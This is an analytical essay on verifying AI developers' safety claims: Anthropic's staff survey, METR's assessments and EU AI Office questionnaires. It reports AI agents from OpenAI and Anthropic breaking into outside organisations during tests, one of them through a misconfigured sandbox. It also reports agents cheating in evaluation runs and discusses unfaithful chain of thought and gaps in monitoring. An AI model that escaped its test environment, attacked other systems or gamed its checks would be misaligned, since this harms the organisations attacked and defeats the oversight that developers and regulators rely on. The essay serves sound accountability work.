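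Months of public use can support Anthropic's conclusion in hindsight, but that evidence came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar problem when he cited the results of a later inspection to defend the Davis-Besse decision. A regulator that had to approve a model before release would need stronger evidence at that point, or would have to limit access to the model until outsiders had tested it.

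METR's independence also had limits. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic and other developers give it free access to their models. Unlike the Pentagon contractors' auditors, METR does not risk losing a fee by being strict, but it still needs the developer's cooperation to see unpublished evidence.

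### What "under 50%" rules out

An employee who put the chance of a drop-in replacement at 45% would have given the same answer, "no", as one who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 respondents had put it at 45% and answered honestly, the survey would still have produced 16 "no" answers. Surveying 1,600 people with the same answer choices would not have fixed this. At most, the result shows that each respondent thought the model was more likely to be below the threshold than above it.

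More respondents would help to show how common a view is among the staff. Suppose the 16 were a random sample and none of them thought a replacement likely. The formula for verification samples can then be turned round to find the largest share of staff, f, who could hold the opposite view and still have a 5% chance of being absent from the sample:

(1 − f)^16 = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

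Even if up to about one in six of the technical staff had disagreed, the survey would therefore have been unlikely to reveal it. Going by the original answers, the share is five of 16, or 31%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 59%. These figures are rough because the respondents were probably not a random sample.

Both figures measure staff opinion, not the probability that the model can do the job. The 16 colleagues were all judging one model, mostly with the same tools, so they could all have overlooked the same ability, whereas inspectors who visit 16 school roofs learn about 16 different roofs. The staff also answered for their own areas of research, so the five dissenters may have been right about theirs even if the model was below the threshold for the company as a whole.

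METR recommended adding an answer such as "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 1%, or letting staff give any percentage. It also asked for a larger sample, more neutral wording, and a description of how long each participant had used the model and with what access. A finer scale would let staff who see almost no risk say so, but it would not show whether they were right, because Anthropic releases too few models to find out how often a 1% estimate about this threshold is wrong.

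Anthropic could test its staff's judgement on smaller questions, though. It could ask them how likely the model is to finish particular tasks, run the model on them, and compare the forecasts with the results. If staff gave the model a 1% chance of finishing each of several hundred tasks and it finished a tenth of them, Anthropic would know not to rely on their low estimates.

### How well people judge AI's effect on their work

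METR doubted the staff's judgement partly because of its own randomised trial, in which experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI tools from early 2025 and others without. The programmers expected the tools to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed they had been 20% faster, but METR found that they had been 19% slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the 19% figure should not be applied to current models. The programmers' misjudgement is more relevant to a staff survey, and using the tools did little to correct it.

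However, these programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's employees make the same mistake, they will tend to overrate Claude, which makes a "no" to the replacement question more credible. The trial is therefore a reason to distrust staff estimates in general, but it does not show that this survey understated the danger. METR worried more specifically that staff would struggle to imagine how well a model could perform with the best possible scaffolding, especially if they had spent little time with it. For example, in the coding test in the table above, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's best result, which an employee who had only used the standard set-up might not have expected.

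Anthropic also asked the 16 employees how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If only one person answered 700%, that answer alone raised the mean from about 115% to 152%. In the Risk Report, Anthropic noted that these estimates were lower than those from earlier surveys. But the earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, so the difference may be due more to who answered than to how capable the model was.

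METR polled 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026. At the median, they reported that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR warned that there were reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Anthropic's median of 100%, or a doubling, is at the top of that range. The similarity is weak evidence for either figure, because both come from people judging their own work and may be too high for the same reason.

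Employees might also have motives to slant their answers. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but saw a "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in an internal survey. An employee may understate what the model can do to avoid holding up a release, or exaggerate it out of pride. An anonymous survey run by an outside body would reduce the first problem more than the second.

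### From replacing researchers to speeding up research

Anthropic next reported a much larger productivity gain, of about four times, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it did not release to the public. It called this figure consistent with its own experience. By then the company was also asking whether AI was dramatically accelerating research, by which it meant doubling the overall pace of AI progress. This addressed part of METR's criticism, since progress could double without AI replacing anyone. But it made the conclusion depend on what staff meant by "productivity".

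*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure because Anthropic did not define it or publish the survey question. An employee might say that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, but some of that work may have been low-value tasks that the employee would not have done without AI. Redwood prefers to ask how much faster everyone at the company would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. Its tentative answer for Anthropic was about 1.55 times, and it believed that well-informed employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

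Even an accurate fourfold gain would not make AI progress four times faster, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Redwood's model of research speed is

research speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is how much faster people work and C is how much more computing power they have for experiments. If L is 4 and C stays at 1, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times as fast. That is close to Anthropic's threshold of 2, which on this model would take a productivity gain of about 5.3 times. Redwood's own guess of 1.55 would speed up progress by only about 18%.

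Redwood Research quotes Anthropic's estimate that reaching the threshold would take a gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain it observed. The same staff estimate could therefore be a tenth of what is needed or most of it, depending on the conversion. Redwood is unsure of the exponents in its formula and considers 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for L. An exponent of 0.3 puts the threshold at a gain of about 21 times, while 0.7 puts it at 3.7 times, which a true fourfold gain would already have passed. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish its own calculation or let an outside party review it.

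Anthropic had also started to track how quickly its models were improving. In the February Risk Report, it judged with low confidence that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year. For Mythos Preview, it argued that any acceleration caused by AI would have come from an earlier model. Redwood considered this backwards, because if a less capable model had sped up research, a more capable one would be expected to speed it up more. A trend can be measured without asking anyone's opinion, but it appears only after the acceleration has begun. METR suggested earlier signs to track, such as spending on AI research and the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.

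For some later models, Anthropic relied on comparison with models it had already assessed. It concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, that the model did not exceed the abilities of the company's most capable model. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Such comparisons are reasonable and save work, but if the company has misjudged the stronger model, the mistake carries over to every model it clears by comparison. Outside review therefore matters most for the model used as the standard. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of its Risk Reports. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

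### What staff notice that tests miss

Staff surveys are still worth running, because employees use a model for work that no test reproduces. The 16 respondents said Opus 4.6 had trouble managing week-long tasks with the usual ambiguity and did not understand the company's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. They also said it missed the consequences of changes that automated checks did not cover, and was slow to change its plans when new information arrived. Some thought it had enough "raw power" for the job and had seen it finish a week's work in less than a day with human help. Anthropic argued that observing real work could be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks, which would presumably also become too easy for a later model.

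Observed failures are better evidence than the count of "no" answers because other people can check them. Anthropic examined how its staff used the model for coding and found that it had failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. One such failure shows little, since people fail at tasks too, but a model that regularly fails at ordinary parts of a job cannot replace the person who does them. Records of those failures, with the instructions and tools the model had, would let an outside assessor judge whether better scaffolding would have prevented them.

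The five dissenting answers could have been useful in the same way. Anthropic could have given the model tasks that would take a junior researcher several weeks in each of the five areas, with the best available scaffolding, and had someone outside the team judge the results. This would have taken longer than messaging five colleagues, but it would have tested the model rather than the wording of their answers.

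Surveys are most valuable for a model that the public cannot use, because almost nobody outside the company can say what it is like to work with. Redwood Research considers asking employees, managers and leaders one of the best ways to estimate how much such a model speeds up research. It would rather hear from people who understand the question in detail than from a representative sample. This is compatible with METR's request for a larger sample, because Anthropic could survey a broad group about the failures they have seen and ask a smaller, well-informed group for forecasts. Redwood would prefer that an outside party conduct the surveys and interviews and ask the same questions at every AI company.

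## Questionnaires sent to AI developers by assessors and regulators

In February 2026, METR began questioning Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about the AI they used in their own work, an approach close to Redwood Research's idea of an outsider putting the same questions to every AI company. The four companies took part voluntarily and could leave at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In August, the European Commission sent questions to AI developers under the EU's AI Act, which lets it fine a company for a misleading answer. By November, the Commission had received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but still did not know how many incidents there had been.

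### What METR asked and what it could test

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, could start running inside a company without human knowledge or permission. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable model at the time, including the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working through a problem. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the model could do, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast their AI was improving.

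METR assessed each company as a whole, while Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 covered one model around the time of its release. Staff can use a model before the public does, so a check tied to the release date may come too late. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters, lists the evidence METR relied on.

| Question | METR's own checks | What the companies told METR |
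|---|---|---|
| What can the agents do? | Six sets of standard tasks and eight open-ended challenges | How the company used agents internally |
| Do agents overstep their instructions or hide what they did? | Cheating in METR's own tests | Incidents the company reported privately |
| Is the chain of thought a fair guide to how a model works? | Tests with the reasoning turned off, and experiments on misleading reasoning | How the model was built, and how the company had not trained it |
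| How well does the company monitor its agents? | A METR researcher's tests inside Anthropic | Descriptions of the monitoring systems |

METR was best able to check what companies said about the agents' abilities. If a company had understated what its model could do, METR could have given the model a task and watched. These tests also needed care, because METR found that agents had cheated in some runs that looked successful.

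METR had to rely more on the companies' word about how they had trained their models. For example, it relied on their statements that they had not intentionally trained the chain of thought to look legible. Such training could make the text more reassuring without making it more accurate. Using the finished model would probably not reveal what had happened in training, so someone would have to read the training records.

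METR also could not confirm, by testing a model, that the company had no better one. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with undeclared material. To rule out a stronger model, METR would have needed something like the company's own records of what it had trained.

### What the companies could withhold

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which unpublished facts could appear in the public report. The public report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on METR's review of the Opus 4.6 evidence, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

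However, the companies could redact or anonymise anything unpublished about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. It removed some interesting supporting details without saying so. Readers therefore have to trust METR about what is missing, though they know that METR saw the removed material.

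The companies could also withdraw without the public knowing. If a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing that its assessment was going badly, the public would still have read about four. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a silent withdrawal would have left no public record. By contrast, the poor scores of the American hospitals that declined to report to Leapfrog became known only because their refusals were on record.

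METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected both the design of the pilot, including these terms, and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, which seems fair. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. That is a bigger loss, because a regulator choosing whom to inspect first would want those comparisons. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

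### Promises that are hard to break

Many more companies have publicly described their safety practices in *frontier safety frameworks*, which explain how AI developers intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

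The researchers found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has kept a promise worded this way. It was similarly hard to check English hospital trusts' declarations that they had "systems in place". Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, so it is also unclear who inside those companies would notice a broken promise.

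Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, but not its quality. They acknowledged that a written commitment may not match what a company does. A company with a poor framework may therefore be careful in practice, and one with a good framework may be careless.

These documents are becoming legal evidence. California requires the largest developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise little. A law can limit the incentive to promise little by specifying what the framework must contain, as the EU's code of practice does for the companies that sign it.

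### The Commission's questions

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, described the office's approach until then as very cooperative. The American law firm Wilson Sonsini reported that the office still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns.

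The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the Brussels news site Euractiv that the safety questions had gone to some developers of the most advanced models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

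In its safety questions, the Commission asked how developers protected their models, including against theft by people or by AI. It asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with the evaluators' recommendations. It also asked how they monitored the use of a model after release.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

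A company can truthfully answer the question about outside evaluators by saying that METR assesses it, but the Commission would learn nothing from that answer alone about redactions or how the assessment went. Article 91 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, lets the Commission request any additional information it needs to judge whether a company complies. The Commission could presumably get the missing details through a compulsory request for METR's private report, even though the assessment itself was voluntary.

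### How much a false answer costs

The first requests were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reported that companies are legally required to answer, but that a company that doesn't will receive another request before it risks a fine. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes fines for ignoring a request but doesn't mention this intermediate step. According to Virkkunen, every company replied, so the difference has not mattered so far.

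The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The company remains fully responsible even if its lawyers supplied the answer, according to *Article 91 power to request documentation and information*. The fines apply to negligent breaches as well as deliberate ones, so developers have a reason to check their answers. A company that took reasonable care and was still wrong would presumably not be fined.

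Whether 3% is enough depends on what honesty would cost. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so the largest fine is €600 million. The honesty condition from the nuclear inspections, with p as the chance of being found out, R the cost of an honest answer and F the fine, can be rearranged as

R < pF/(1 − p)

If the developer thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught, the largest fine deters it from lying only if answering honestly would cost it less than €150 million. At a 5% chance, the limit falls to about €32 million. Even €150 million is less than three days of this company's turnover, and delaying an important model could easily cost more.

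Beyond the fine, the AI Office can deter a company by requiring it to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, asking it to withdraw a model. But the threat of withdrawal also raises R. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen said in October that a company which calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That is sensible, but it gives a company that is unsure about its model a reason to choose milder words.

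### When the AI Office can look for itself

The AI Office can raise p by examining a model. Under the wording quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it may do so to assess compliance if a company's answers are insufficient, or to investigate EU-wide risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

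A wrong answer that is detailed and confident will not look insufficient, so if the AI Office examined models only after poor answers, it would have the same blind spot as the American chemical programme. The second ground seems broader, because the office could use it to examine a model whose developer had answered every question well.

Examining a model would leave some of the August questions open. Giving the model tasks cannot show an evaluator whether a test environment is sealed off, because that depends on the company's computers and how its staff have configured them. Mondaq describes powers to inspect premises and interview people, but ties them to AI systems, such as a product that a developer builds on its own model. A test of an unreleased model may fall outside those powers. The office would then have to judge the test environment largely from documents, much as the Healthcare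 Commission's assessors judged the wards at Mid Staffordshire.

Sources also disagree about whether the Act covers such tests. It exempts some research, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this puts testing outside the Commission's authority. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, however, people familiar with the case said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a company could describe its released products fully and leave out its riskiest work without breaking the Act.

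### What the companies knew, and when

A developer can answer a questionnaire honestly and still be wrong, because it may not know what its own AI systems have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

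If a regulator had asked OpenAI on 14 July whether any of its models had attacked another organisation, the company would have answered honestly but wrongly, "none that we know of", unless someone there already suspected the truth. By 17 July the attack was public, so that answer would have been harder to defend, and a careful company could have added that it had yet to check whether its own tests were involved. From 20 July the honest answer would have been "probably one". OpenAI could have given all three answers in good faith, but only the last would have given the regulator accurate information.

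Anthropic's case took longer to come to light. The company disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the tests dated back to April. At least three months therefore passed between the earliest test and the disclosure. It is unclear when Anthropic's staff first realised what had happened, and therefore whether "none that we know of" would have been an honest answer in May or June.

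According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a configuration error at Irregular, a company that helped with the tests, gave Claude real internet access in what should have been a simulation. If the Commission had asked in the spring whether Anthropic's test environments were isolated, Anthropic might have mistakenly said yes because it believed Irregular had isolated them. Chevron was in the same position if, as it says, its consultant hid the false laboratory results from it.

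Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the companies sometimes seem not to know what their own agents are doing, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. She also said that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She did not say whether the companies had failed to report those cases or had reported them later.

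A company's count of incidents means little unless the regulator knows how thoroughly the company looked for them. A company that examines every log may report five incidents, while one that examines none reports zero. A regulator would learn more by asking when someone last tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment, who made the attempt, and what share of the test logs anyone has reviewed. The company would know the answers, and an inspector could check them against original records.

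The AI Office could also compare developers' incident reports with reports from organisations that were attacked, as the American inspector general compared nursing homes' reports of falls with hospital claims. Hugging Face, for example, knew that it had been attacked before OpenAI knew who had done it. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, but neither these nor the comparison would reveal an attack that nobody had noticed.

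### The follow-up questions

On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are more specific than those sent in August, and it would be much easier to prove later that an answer was wrong.

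The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

The Commission took almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face to ask these questions, although it had no enforcement powers for the first three weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic could have changed their test environments several times in those months. The answers may help the Commission decide whether the companies broke the law, but the questions came too late to affect how either one handled the attacks.

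### Evaluators inside the company

METR also reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have disclosed these in a questionnaire because it did not know about them. Someone at Anthropic had initiated the work. METR hopes to do the same at other companies, and wants outside assessments of how developers use AI internally to become regular practice across the industry.

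An on-site evaluator can look at original records, talk to engineers and notice things that nobody thought to ask about. But the arrangement works only if someone acts on the findings. The NRC's resident inspector at Davis-Besse saw a photograph of the rusty reactor head in 2000, but the agency did not follow it up. An evaluator inside an AI company would need the right to report problems to someone outside it who has both the power and a duty to act.

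Other proposals would give more of the checking to the regulator. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories wrote that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. Computing power is a promising place to start, because a developer that understated its use would have to make the figure consistent with electricity bills and data centre contracts, some of which other companies also hold.

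### Secrecy, cost, expertise and speed

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. Details of their security could help thieves, and an unreleased model is valuable to competitors. The METR pilot suggests that companies will show an outsider a good deal if they can control what becomes public. The need for secrecy justifies limiting what is published, but not what a regulator sees. A regulator could read the full findings and publish a shorter account that notes which company had withheld what.

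Cost is a weaker objection to inspecting AI developers than to inspection in other industries. Stelling and colleagues found only 12 AI companies with published safety frameworks, far fewer than the schools or defence contractors that other regulators oversee. An assessment like METR's takes far more work than a school visit, and METR's also took up a substantial number of hours at each company. Even so, a regulator could afford to inspect every large developer rather than a sample.

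Finding qualified people is harder, because they have to understand the newest models well enough to notice what a company has left out, and AI developers want to hire the same people. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could decline to take part next time, which puts pressure on METR to be lenient. A legal right of access would remove that pressure. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and can bring in outside experts, although it would need enough of them to examine several companies at once.

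Speed is the hardest problem. METR published its report on 19 May, about nine weeks after its assessment period ended on 16 March, according to its *Featured Research*. That is quick for 300 pages, but a company could have begun using a stronger model by the time anyone read them. METR warned that it expected the risks it had studied to grow substantially in the coming months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

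A yearly audit would suit some answers better than others. Answers about how long a company keeps its test logs, who can approve a risky test and whether outsiders may report what they find probably change slowly, and an auditor can check them against records. A statement about what a model cannot do holds only until the company starts using a better model. The regulator could require a new check then, before staff give the new model access to important systems, instead of waiting for the next yearly audit.
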